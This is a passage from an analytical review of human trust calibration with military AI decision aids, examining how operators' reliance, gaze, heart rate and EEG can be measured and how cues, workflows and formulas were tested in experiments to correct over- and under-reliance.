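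Orders can also make reliance a poor measure of trust. Raees and Papangelis do not report how often people have to rely on a system they distrust, but it may be common in armed forces. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to engage quickly and follow the system, so their engagement records cannot show how far each operator believed the display. If operators rely too much on a system, retraining them will help only if the cause is their own belief in it. If the cause is workload or a standing order, the commander has to change that instead.

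Agreement with the machine is an even weaker sign of trust. Suppose the operator who is right 75 per cent of the time never looks at the drone's answers. If his errors are unrelated to the drone's, he will still agree with it on a yes-or-no question in 70 per cent of good-weather inspections and 50 per cent of bad-weather ones. Someone who saw only these rates might conclude that he was sensibly adjusting his trust to the weather. Ma and colleagues, who used agreement to measure trust, acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a person who followed the AI from one who had already reached the same answer.

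Researchers have responded by measuring appropriate reliance rather than trust. In the definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, this is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. In most of the 22 studies they reviewed, people give an answer, see the AI's, and can then change their own. A person who drops a wrong answer for correct advice, or keeps a right answer against incorrect advice, has relied appropriately in that case. Trust ratings cannot establish this, since people may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them, and neither can a log of the machine's errors, which leaves out the person's first answer.

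How much people rely on a machine is also separate from how well they choose when to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and counts the losses from relying too much or too little separately from the losses from failing to tell cases apart. The rested drone operator who takes over in bad weather uses the drone for half of his inspections and gets 82.5 right. A colleague of equal skill who chooses by tossing a coin also uses it for half, but gets only 72.5 right. Telling the colleague to trust the drone less would not help, because his problem is ignoring the weather.

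### Whether a good display would be enough

Operators could perhaps make all these comparisons themselves if the machine showed them how reliable it was at that moment, and then nobody would need to keep a record of the operators. Some evidence supports this view. Okamura and Yamada cite earlier research, including a study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a continually updated display of a system's confidence improved people's trust calibration and the team's results.

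Okamura and Yamada's own experiment was less encouraging. Participants who had a continuous display of the drone's reliability but received no warnings did 15 per cent of inspections by hand in good weather and 22 per cent in bad, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group had only 28 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the two researchers think participants might have learned to use the display with more time. But most participants kept using the drone when it was right half the time, even though the display showed its reliability falling.

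A display works by itself only if its figure is right under current conditions, including those the designers did not foresee. A display based on the same faulty classification that misled the Patriot crews would probably have shown high confidence in that classification. Operators also have to notice the figure, understand what it means for their task, and have the time and authority to act on it.

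Operators must also know how good they are. The display gives the operator A, but he has to compare it with S, his own estimate of his ability, which may be wrong. If the tired drone operator still thinks he is right 75 per cent of the time, he will see 50 on the display, take over and finish with 67.5, as he did with the alarm. Better self-knowledge would help him, but it does not always help. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment in which calibrating people's self-confidence reduced errors where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, and increased them where it did not.

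A subtler problem arises when the operator knows things the machine does not. Suppose an analyst and her software examine 400 vehicles, some of them missile launchers and some decoys. The software gives each vehicle a 40 or 60 per cent chance of being a launcher. Before seeing this figure, the analyst leans towards either launcher or decoy. The table shows the number of launchers in each of the four resulting groups of 100 vehicles.

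| | Software shows 40 per cent | Software shows 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst leans towards decoy | 15 | 75 |
| Analyst leans towards launcher | 65 | 45 |

The software's figures are exactly right on average, since 80 of the 200 vehicles in the first column are launchers and 120 of the 200 in the second. The analyst's leaning is also informative. But the best decoys fool both, so when both point to a launcher, the vehicle is more likely to be a decoy. An analyst who reasonably treats a higher figure, or her own stronger impression, as evidence for a launcher can classify at most 270 vehicles correctly, compared with 280 for someone who knew the table.

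In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that there are infinitely many such situations, where perfectly calibrated confidence figures still prevent a rational person from making the best decisions. The proof does not show that these situations are common, and in the example the loss is only ten vehicles in 400. They also proved that the problem disappears if the machine's confidence is suitably aligned with the person's. One way to align them is to calibrate the machine's figures separately for each level of the operator's confidence. Designers would then have to record what operators thought before they saw the machine's answer. In use, operators would have to give their own judgement of each case before the display could show the right figure.

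## What can be measured about the machine and the operator

Premise 3 holds only if someone can measure operators' behaviour well enough and soon enough to act on it. They also need to measure how often the machine is right, because accepting every answer is sensible when the software is right 95 per cent of the time but reckless when it is right half the time. Laboratory researchers usually set the machine's error rate in advance, so they already know it. Armed forces have to measure the error rate themselves, and it can change while they are doing so.

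### Error rates

The simplest measure of a machine is its error rate on cases with known answers. Testers run the software on vehicles that somebody has already identified on the ground, and count the mistakes. A short test reveals little about rare mistakes. If the software makes none in n cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate is approximately 3/n, by a standard approximation. After a hundred cases without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. In the Patriot example, misclassifying one friendly sortie in 10,000 was enough to make about four of every thirteen missile warnings false. To rule out a rate that high, testers would need some 30,000 cases without a mistake.

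In war, units learn late or never whether the software identified a target correctly, and the cases they can check are a biased sample. Suppose the software examines 100 missile launchers and 100 decoys, and marks 90 of the launchers and 20 of the decoys as launchers. If the unit strikes all 110 marked vehicles and inspects the wreckage, it will find that 82 per cent were launchers, but it will not discover the ten launchers the software missed, because nobody attacked or inspected the unmarked vehicles.

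Scielzo and Lin (2025) avoided this difficulty in their F-16 simulator study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Whenever a participant destroyed a target or dismissed one as a decoy, the experimenter sent a report with the correct answer, which few pilots could expect in combat.

### Stated confidence

A system's confidence figures are calibrated if 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and so on for every other confidence level. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, then labels another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points at the higher level and calibrated at the lower one. Testers call the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each level, the expected calibration error, and here it is 10 percentage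 points.

A low calibration error does not make software useful. A program that gives every vehicle a 50 per cent chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated if half of them are launchers, but it cannot help anyone tell the launchers from the other vehicles.

An enemy can also make the calibration wrong without altering the software. Suppose testers used equal numbers of launchers and decoys, and four out of five vehicles with a score of 80 per cent were launchers. The enemy then fields four decoys for every launcher. If both look as they did in the test, there will be four decoys with that score for every four launchers, instead of one, so a vehicle scoring 80 per cent has only an even chance of being a launcher. Scielzo and Lin's participants had orders to treat any score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. If a pilot facing the extra decoys followed the same orders,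 about half the vehicles attacked on scores just above 80 per cent would be decoys. Correcting the scores would require new data on which vehicles were really launchers, which the unit lacks.

### Unfamiliar inputs and change over time

Some checks on the machine work without knowing the correct answer. Software can compare each new image with the training images and flag any that differ by more than a set amount. This takes a fraction of a second, so the operator can get the warning together with the machine's answer. But an image may be flagged even when the machine is right, as with a truck in a new paint scheme. A well-made decoy looks like the launchers in the training images, so the machine may mistake it for a real one without any flag being raised. When a unit moves from desert to forest, nearly every image may be flagged, and operators will want someone to make the check less sensitive.

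Tracking the software's accuracy over time can show whether it is getting worse, provided the true answers become known for enough of its results. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. With 50 checked results a week, chance typically moves the weekly figure by about 4 points, so the fall would probably be noticeable. With only ten, chance moves it by 9 or 10 points, and the fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

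After a software update, the unit largely has to start counting results again, because earlier results are evidence about the earlier version. Developers can run the new version on the old test cases to see whether it has lost any ability, but those cases do not reflect what the enemy has changed since. The unit can also watch for sudden shifts in the software's average confidence or in the share of vehicles it marks as launchers. Such shifts are quick to notice, but a rise in the share marked as launchers could mean either that the software has deteriorated or that the enemy has brought up more launchers.

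### What operators do

The easiest operator measure to collect is how often people accept or override the machine's answers, because the software can log each choice as it happens. A high acceptance rate may reflect trust, but it can also result from deadlines, orders or operators independently reaching the same answer. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* likewise cautions against treating reliance as trust.

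A supervisor who later obtains the true answers can count how many of the machine's errors each operator caught. This is a much better measure than trust, but it is slow. If the software is right nine times in ten, 100 marks contain about ten errors. If an analyst caught five of those ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from 19 to 81 per cent. The supervisor would need several hundred checked marks to conclude much about one person.

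It helps to record whether operators looked at the evidence before they decided. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) recorded this in a simulated rescue after a tornado. The researchers worked for CAE USA, which develops military training systems, and Perceptronics Solutions, which helped develop the drone-control interface. They analysed data from 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the armed forces. In four 12-minute missions, participants used four or eight drones to find survivors and deliver supplies. The system suggested flight paths, which were good in some three-minute blocks and poor in others. Participants could inspect a suggestion, or accept or reject it unread. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout.

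Participants accepted suggestions unread more often at higher ratings, as Hartzler and colleagues had predicted, but the relationship was modest. Participants opened 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 unread, so the experiment provides little evidence about unread acceptance, the behaviour closest to over-trust. Hartzler and colleagues think participants checked so often because they were not busy enough.

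Checking time is the interval between the machine's answer and the operator's response. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, people usually decide faster when they trust the system. They also decide faster when the case is easy, when they have had more practice or when they are in a hurry, so a short time does not prove trust. A very short time can still show that the operator did not check the answer. An analyst who needs a minute to check a mark cannot have checked one that she accepted in three seconds. A long time is weaker evidence that she did check, because she may have been doing something else.

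### What operators report

Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust itself because operators report it directly. Most have several items, and operators fill them in after the task. By then, operators may misremember what they thought during the task, and their answers match their actual reliance only imperfectly, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review.

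Hartzler and colleagues tried asking participants for a 1-to-5 rating during the task. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each report, and participants pressed a key to raise, lower or keep their rating. They often ignored the prompt until a researcher told them to respond. The ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well the missions went.

Scielzo and Lin tested the rating again in their F-16 simulator, in a project that CAE USA funded itself. They recruited 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Participants directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences in four missions, each with five possible targets. Trust averaged 3.82 in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in those with mostly bad ones.

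The difference is large, but participants learned the truth after each decision, so it shows that people lower their trust ratings after being told the machine was wrong. The ratings may also have been slow to follow changes. In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, yet average trust was not significantly lower than in the mission where all five were good. If this result holds in larger samples, it is useful for joint monitoring, because a supervisor who compared the ratings with the machine's record would see the gap between them.

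To tell whether a rating shows over-trust, the supervisor has to compare it with the machine's accuracy, but a rating of 3.8 on a five-point scale can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 84 per cent. Asking operators "How many of the next ten marks do you expect to be right?" would put both figures in the same units. Operators may still not answer honestly if they know that a commander will read their answers.

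Researchers usually judge measures based on gaze, heart rate and brain activity by how well they predict these ratings, and a model trained on poor ratings will reproduce their errors.

### Gaze

An eye tracker records where a person looks, typically dozens of times a second or more. Researchers usually assume that people who distrust a machine spend more time checking it. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (2024), Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues at Southern Methodist University and CAE USA tested this with eye-tracking data from the tornado experiment. They split each person's trust ratings into low and high at that person's median, then trained software to predict whether a rating was low or high from the 30 seconds of gaze data before it.

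The best version of the software was 76 per cent accurate, no better than a program that ignored the eye data and labelled every case "low trust". It found all the cases of low trust, and 76 per cent of the cases it labelled low were correct. These three figures are consistent only if it labelled practically every case low. None of the other versions did better. The software was useless for detecting over-trust because it almost never recognised high trust.

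Gibbs and colleagues had to train their software separately on each person because a version meant to work across people did not perform well. They also left out six participants whose trust ratings varied too little. That made sense for training the software, but it removed the people who might matter most, since joint monitoring should find operators whose trust stays the same whatever the machine does.

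Researchers do not agree on which gaze patterns indicate trust. Gibbs and colleagues associated high trust with steadier, more concentrated gaze. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found that people who rated an automated system's performance more highly moved their eyes between displays more randomly. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* linked higher trust to less looking at the machine. All three findings could be true, since a person who trusts the software to watch one dial can concentrate on a map or glance around. But the designer of an alarm has to know which pattern to look for in a particular task.

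Gaze is easier to interpret when it is used only to tell whether the operator looked at something. An operator whose eyes never landed on the drone footage did not check it. Camera-based driver monitoring in partly automated cars is based on the same reasoning. But looking at the footage does not prove that the operator checked it, because a tired person can stare at a screen and take nothing in.

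### Heart rate and skin conductance

Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, both change within seconds. Researchers take them as signs of stress or arousal, from which they infer unease about the machine. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* links lower skin conductance with higher trust, and *Persona-PhysioSync AV* describes a 2020 driving study in which people trusted human drivers more than automated ones, and their skin conductance was consistent with this. Heat, exertion and fear, all of which occur in combat aircraft, also affect both measures.

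Scielzo and Lin fitted participants with a wrist sensor meant to record both. Interference from the simulator's metal shell with the wireless signal, together with mistakes in the procedure, meant they had usable heart data from the pilots only. They compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after each report of the true answer with heart rate during the rest of the mission. On a logarithmic scale relative to each pilot's average, the mean was −0.03 around the reports (standard deviation 0.28) and −0.01 during the rest of the mission (standard deviation 0.27).

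This difference was statistically significant, as a tiny difference can be when a sensor takes many readings. If the readings roughly follow a bell curve, someone who compared one reading from near a report with one from another time, and guessed that the lower came from near the report, would be right about 52 per cent of the time. Scielzo and Lin call this a preliminary relationship between heart rate and trust, but the test did not compare heart rate with the trust ratings, and half of each window came before the pilot received the news.

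In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose estimating trust from workload, stress and emotion, generally treating higher stress as a sign of lower trust. Their framework is conceptual and they have not tested it. It could go wrong in a case like the Patriot shootings. A crew with a minute to decide whether a missile is coming at them is surely under stress, so the framework would probably estimate low trust and respond by reassuring them, even as they acted on a false warning.

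### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp and can follow changes within thousandths of a second. In *Detecting Human Trust Calibration in Automation*, Choo and Nam (2022) recorded EEG while participants took an Air Force multitasking test that resembles some of the work of flying. Participants watched four dials and either counted the automation's failures or stepped in by pressing a button, according to YangLu's *Classifier + EEG*, a catalogue entry hosted by King's College London. Choo and Nam varied how often the automation failed, and told participants that either experts or novices had developed it. They then trained a neural network to estimate trust from the EEG. The network did better than three other types of software, and its accuracy was 94 per cent, according to Gibbs and colleagues.

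Only 13 people took part, and the network may not have detected trust. People watching unreliable automation see and react to more failures, and their EEG may reflect those reactions. If so, the EEG would only indicate how often the machine failed, which the machine's own log already records. YangLu also doubts whether the result would apply to Air Force operations without a sample covering a range of skills and backgrounds.

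Another approach, used in *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018), is to look for the brain's response when a person watches a machine make a mistake. The drawback for monitoring over-trust is that an operator who is not checking the machine will not see the mistake.

The hardest test for any of this software is whether it works on a new person. *Towards Generalizable Learning Models for EEG-Based Identification of Pain Perception* (2025) attributes differences in signals between people to head anatomy, electrode placement, brain dynamics and noise. Researchers can test for this by training the software on data from everyone except one person, testing it on that person, and repeating the process for each person. The task is much easier when the training data includes other recordings from the person being tested.

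Recent trust studies have mostly used the easier test. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) studied ten students supervising a simulated robot arm that placed objects correctly either 90 or 30 per cent of the time. Students reported changes in trust with a slider. Measures of how closely different brain regions worked in step often predicted the slider better than signal strength did, though the improvement varied widely between people. But each student had a separate model, tested on a random tenth of that student's recording, so some test points may have come from moments close to the training points. Blinks also contaminated the slower brain waves so badly that the team discarded everything below 9.5 cycles per second.

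*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used more sensors and a more military task. On four separate days, twelve people reviewed a simulated AI's reports of troop movements in satellite data. The AI was right 67 or 84 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence did not always match its accuracy. Two trained staff fitted participants with sensors for brain activity, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and gaze. A model of trust combined the sensor data with button clicks and background questionnaires. It scored 0.64 on trials not used to train it, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its typical error was about 60 per cent of the error from always guessing the average.

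This is probably the best of these results, but the unseen trials came from the same twelve people as the training trials. If some of them tended to give high ratings and others low ones, part of the model's score could come from identifying the participant. Rindfuss and colleagues leave tests on new people to future work.

A related team from the same two universities, UC Davis and the University of Colorado Boulder, published a more elaborate EEG model in August 2026. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) found that the model's estimates followed people's ratings more closely than those of two simpler models, although its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the better of the two. They acknowledge that research on measuring trust from physiological signals still has problems with validation and generalisation.

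*PPTP* (2025), a study of people working with a robot, reports 74.3 per cent accuracy in sorting trust into seven levels. Random guessing would be about 14 per cent accurate if the levels were equally common. Accuracy was lower for the middle and highest levels, and the highest is the most important one for an over-trust alarm to recognise.

Sensors may measure the operator's condition better than they measure the operator's trust. Yiu, Ng and colleagues used EEG from 24 people in a flight simulator to detect when pilots had lost track of what the automation was doing, with a test accuracy of 99 per cent. *Methodologies Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Cognitive Decrements in Aviation Environments*, a review aimed at US naval aviation, found that sensors show promise for detecting fatigue, lack of oxygen and disorientation, again in simulated settings. Such readings would not show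 what the operator thinks of the machine, but a commander could use them to estimate the operator's own chance of success, which matters when the operator is sometimes better than the machine and sometimes worse.

### False alarms

Even a detector much better than these would raise many false alarms, because over-trust affects only some decisions. Suppose operators over-trust the machine in 50 of every 1,000 decisions. A detector that catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

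| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No over-trust | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30 per cent. If each decision takes 30 seconds, the 1,000 decisions take just over eight hours, and a flag appears about every four minutes. Operators who find that most flags are wrong will have good reason to ignore them. The detector would have to flag only about 1 per cent of the sound decisions, instead of 10 per cent, for four flags in five to be right.

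A larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms when over-trust is rarer. With 5 cases in 1,000 decisions instead of 50, the same detector would catch 4 and raise nearly 100 false alarms. With 200 cases, two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Good training could therefore make the detector less useful by reducing over-trust.

Reading the machine's record alongside the operator's can reduce false flags. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions are made in haze, where the software does badly, and these include 40 of the 50 cases of over-trust. A detector that runs only in haze catches 32 of those 40 and wrongly flags 16 of the other 160 decisions. It raises 48 flags instead of 135, and two-thirds of them are correct, but it catches 32 of the 50 cases overall instead of 40. This is the strongest practical argument for joint monitoring so far, although it depends on knowing when the machine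 is likely to be wrong.

### Alerts and later reviews

A real-time alert should be based on behavior the software can observe directly. The software can record that the operator accepted an answer without opening the evidence, accepted it too quickly to have checked it, or never looked at the relevant part of the screen. If the machine has also flagged the input as unfamiliar, or is working in conditions where it is known to do badly, there is a good case for asking the operator to look again. The software does not need to infer how much the operator trusts the machine, because the alert makes sense even if the operator was only in a hurry. Whether operators act better after such an alert needs to be tested in experiments.

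Acceptance and override rates belong in a later review, once enough true answers are known to show which decisions were mistakes. Questionnaires, trust ratings, and the machine's error rate and calibration belong there too. A squadron could review these measures after an exercise, since the organisers know what every target really was.

Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity do not yet measure trust well enough for either purpose. The studies took place in laboratories and simulators with a few dozen people at most, and in the only one that tried to apply a gaze model across people, the model failed. A commander who retrained or removed an operator based on such readings would have little to justify the decision.

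Premise 3 therefore holds for checking, which software can measure within seconds, but not for trust. Even so, measuring whether operators check the machine would do little for a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado, because that crew had looked at its display and had little else to check it against.

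## Experiments that correct the operator's reliance

Premise 4 claims that acting on both records improves reliance by more than the monitoring costs. Laboratory experiments can test the benefit by comparing people who get this kind of help with people who do not. A system that detects a mismatch between the operator's reliance and the machine's reliability can respond in several ways:

- It can show a trust cue.
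- It can change the order of work, so that the operator has to answer before seeing the machine's answer.
- It can change the level of automation, for example by turning off automatic mode when haze comes in.
- It can weight the two judgements and let a formula settle the answer.
- It can refer the case to someone else, such as a rested colleague or a specialist.

Trust cues and changes of order leave the decision with the operator. A wrong estimate of the operator's ability does more damage under the other responses, because they take away some of the operator's control over the decision. The experiments below mostly test cues, order and weighting, and none involves referring a case to a third person.

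### A warning in the storm

The road inspections used as an example earlier come from an online experiment by Okamura and Yamada. Participants flew a simulated drone along a route with 30 checkpoints, ten of which had potholes, and had to inspect 22 of the 30. At each one they pressed a button either to let the drone inspect the road or to look at the picture themselves. They did three practice inspections, then six in good weather. A thunderstorm then began, the screen darkened, and the drone's success rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent. An indicator displayed the drone's reliability throughout. Participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

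The software counted a choice as over-trust if the participant used the drone when a person would do better. It gave a cue if the current choice and at least one of the previous two counted as over-trust. Each participant was in a group that received either no cue or one of four: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, the written message "This choice might not be a good idea", or a picture of a drone with cartoon eyes. The cue came just after the participant pressed the button, so its effect shows mainly in later choices. A warning with that timing would come too late for an irreversible decision, such as firing a missile.

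The abstract reports 116 participants, although 194 took part. The other 78 accidentally flew the drone off the route and ran out of time before inspecting 15 checkpoints, the minimum for the analysis. Excluding 40 per cent of the participants weakens the random assignment. It may also have removed some of the more careful people, because participants who strayed had less time to recover if they also inspected by hand. Inspecting by hand would not have excluded anyone by itself, since 15 manual inspections and the flights between them should take 375 of the 510 seconds allowed.

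The table shows the results for those who remained. The storm figures cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

| Cue | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

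People without cues kept relying on the drone despite the reliability display, whereas all four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than before it. Okamura and Yamada measured the size of each change with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left unexplained. It was 0.04 without a cue, 0.21 for the tone, 0.32 for the cartoon eyes, 0.35 for the triangle and 0.69 for the message. Partial eta squared was 0.15 for the difference between groups in how much they changed. Only the message group inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than the group without cues did.

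The message also improved sensitivity, a measure of how well the person and the drone together told damaged roads from sound ones, where guessing scores 0. The message group scored 0.92 and the group without cues 0.38 (Cohen's d = 0.75). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. But people who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86 per cent of the time, so raising the share of manual inspections from 22 to 63 per cent should lift accuracy from about 58 to 73 per cent. The observed figures were 60 and 72 per cent, so the gain was about as large as expected, but six inspections per person were probably too few to confirm it.

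The message helped even after allowing for the extra time that manual inspections take. At the speeds Okamura and Yamada planned for, the message group would have produced about 1.9 correct results a minute in the storm, compared with 1.7 for the group without cues.

### Whether the software measured the operator

Okamura and Yamada decided who was over-trusting the drone without measuring each participant's skill. They designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75 per cent of the time on average, and assumed that everyone was better than the drone in the storm. The 86 per cent success rate supports that assumption for the group as a whole, but it comes from inspections that people chose to do by hand. Those who left the work to the drone may have been worse at it, and the cue was bad advice for anyone who would have been right less than half the time.

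Because of this assumption, the weather alone determined whether using the drone counted as over-trust. The software worked like a storm alarm that stayed silent for people who were already inspecting by hand. This had the advantage of showing fewer messages. People in the message group saw an average of about 1.8 over the six storm inspections, while an alarm at every inspection would have shown them six. But a single message when the storm began would have been even less intrusive, and the experiment had no group that received one. The experiment therefore shows that a well-worded warning works better than a reliability display, but leaves open whether the software had to monitor the operator to give it.

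The wording may also have mattered more than the timing. "This choice might not be a good idea" is close to an instruction about which button to press. People could have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone, which would mean they had only transferred their reliance from one machine to another. Nobody received a false warning, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have questioned one.

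Okamura and Yamada (2020) ran a follow-up with 70 people, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, using only the written message. The software now also showed it for under-trust, when participants inspected by hand although the drone was better. The weather changed twice, with eight inspections in each period, and the drone was right 88 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in storms. This time they checked manual skill beforehand, but on 32 other people, who were right 83 per cent of the time in good weather and 79 per cent in storms. The drone was therefore only five points better in good weather, and a participant who was somewhat better than average at manual inspection would have been right to ignore the under-trust message.

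| Weather and group | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good: no cue | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good: message | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm: no cue | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm: message | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The figures are the shares of inspections that people did by hand. When the weather improved, people with the message went back to using the drone, so the message had not made them avoid it altogether. But people who started in a storm and received no cues also nearly doubled their manual inspections in the second storm, from 32 to 63 per cent. Their sensitivity was 0.67, close to the 0.73 of those with the message. They had already seen the drone in both kinds of weather, which may be why they adjusted without a cue. The evidence is weak because each group had only 14 to 21 people, but it suggests that practice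 in both conditions could provide much of the cue's benefit.

### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring both the machine and its operator. Their main experiment had 293 participants, 289 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants used a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours to predict whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The AI was right in 70 per cent of cases, about as often as people working alone.

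Each participant first judged 20 cases unaided. The software built rules that imitated that person's decisions, and the participant could then correct them. To estimate the person's chance of judging a new case correctly, the software tested the rules on ten similar cases, giving each result more weight the more closely that case resembled the new one. If the rules get eight of ten nearly identical cases right, the estimate is 80 per cent. If the ten cases resemble the new one only as much as two typical cases in the data resemble each other, the estimate drops to 65 per cent, because the software counts half of each result as a guess. In the earlier trial with 30 people, the estimates correlated at 0.48 with people's actual accuracy, so they were informative but imprecise.

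Participants then judged 20 more cases. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. The other three used the estimate of the person's ability in different ways:

- Direct display put the person's and the AI's estimated chances of being right side by side, together with the recommendation.
- Adaptive workflow asked people to answer before seeing the recommendation, but only when the software estimated that they were more likely to be right than the AI.
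- Adaptive recommendation hid the AI's answer in those same cases and showed only an explanation of which details had influenced it.

People working alone got 72.1 per cent right, and people who saw the AI's confidence got 72.0 per cent. Accuracy was 75.8 per cent with direct display, 76.7 with adaptive workflow and 75.4 with adaptive recommendation. Adaptive workflow's gain over showing the AI's confidence was 4.7 percentage points (roughly half a standard deviation), or about one more correct answer in 20 cases. Only this gain was statistically significant (p = 0.027; p = 0.078 for each of the other two).

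The improvement came mostly from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants accepted its errors less often under all three strategies, although the difference was not quite significant for direct display. They accepted its correct answers about as often as before. Better calibration should produce this pattern. However, when the AI had low confidence but was right, people in the group whose advice was hidden did worse than those who saw the AI's confidence, perhaps because they had got used to working without the advice.

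Direct display is the fairest test of whether information about the operator helps, because it added that information without changing the order of work or hiding anything. Its 3.8-point gain could be due to chance. A quarter of the people who used it said they ignored the estimates, and nearly as many doubted that software could judge their ability. Adaptive workflow did better, but it combined the estimate with a step that makes people think for themselves. Ma and colleagues had no group that always answered first, so it is unclear how much of the 4.7-point gain came from choosing the right moments to ask. An armed force could collect the 20 unaided answers in training, without monitoring anyone at work.

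### Choosing when to speak

Operators soon stop noticing a warning that is always on. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, therefore tried to predict when a cue would make a difference. Their system, Pred-RC, estimates the probability that a person will hand the next task to the AI, with and without a cue, and compares both estimates with the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 90 per cent chance of success. If a cue would raise the person's probability of using the AI from 50 to 80 per cent, it narrows the gap from 40 points to 10 and is worth showing. If it would raise that probability only from 85 to 88 per cent, the gap narrows by just three points, and the system can omit the cue.

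Fukuchi and Yamada tested Pred-RC with crowdworkers in Japan, using distorted characters of the kind websites use to keep out automated programs. For each of 60 images, the workers decided whether to type the characters themselves or give the image to an AI that could read some styles well and others not at all. The cue was the AI's confidence. The researchers trained Pred-RC on the choices of 151 people who had been shown cues at random, and it predicted choices with up to 81.6 per cent accuracy. They then tested it live on 52 others.

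With randomly timed cues, performance declined as people saw fewer of them. It declined less when Pred-RC chose when to give cues, though the difference was small (partial eta squared 0.035). The comparison group was made up of the people who had supplied the training data, so participants were not randomly assigned. Pred-RC's contribution was to reduce interruptions while keeping decisions similar.

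Pred-RC also has a flaw in its target, which is to make the operator's probability of using the AI equal to the AI's chance of success. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time on some kind of case and the operator 50 per cent, the operator should always use the AI and get 70 per cent right. An operator who used it for a random 70 per cent of such cases would get only 64 per cent right. This did little harm in the experiment, because the AI's chance of success was usually close to either 0 or 100 per cent. In a military task where that chance was less extreme, the system would also have to estimate the operator's own skill, which it does not do.

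Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built a system that asks the operator for help. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, worked with software that sorted pictures of animals and vehicles into ten classes. For each of 50 pictures, the software indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. Every participant used two versions, both right 80 per cent of the time. One estimated its confidence from the probability it assigned to its answer. The other used an additional network trained to predict whether the answer was correct.

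In the first round, with eight people, the version with better self-assessment reduced needless takeovers from 9.4 to 4.1 per session and uncaught machine errors from 4.8 to 2.4. Team accuracy rose from 90 to 95 per cent, and participants rated their trust about 34 per cent higher. In a second round, with eight other people, the system also predicted each participant's trust and willingness to help, and the version with better self-assessment again performed better.

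This live test gave a clear result, but it is not evidence for monitoring operators. Both versions adapted to the operator in the same way, so the gain came from the machine's better information about its own errors. The operators' ability also hardly varied. An average of 2.4 uncaught errors in 50 pictures accounts for practically all of the remaining 5 per cent, so people made almost no mistakes when they took over. Monitoring their skill would therefore have added little useful information.

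### Combining the judgements by formula

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, used a contextual bandit to decide which opinions to trust. This kind of algorithm picks one of several options, receives feedback on the choice, and gradually learns which option suits which circumstances. Theirs estimated the best answer from the details of the case, the AI's answer and the person's answers. It then labeled each opinion trustworthy if it agreed with that estimate and untrustworthy otherwise.

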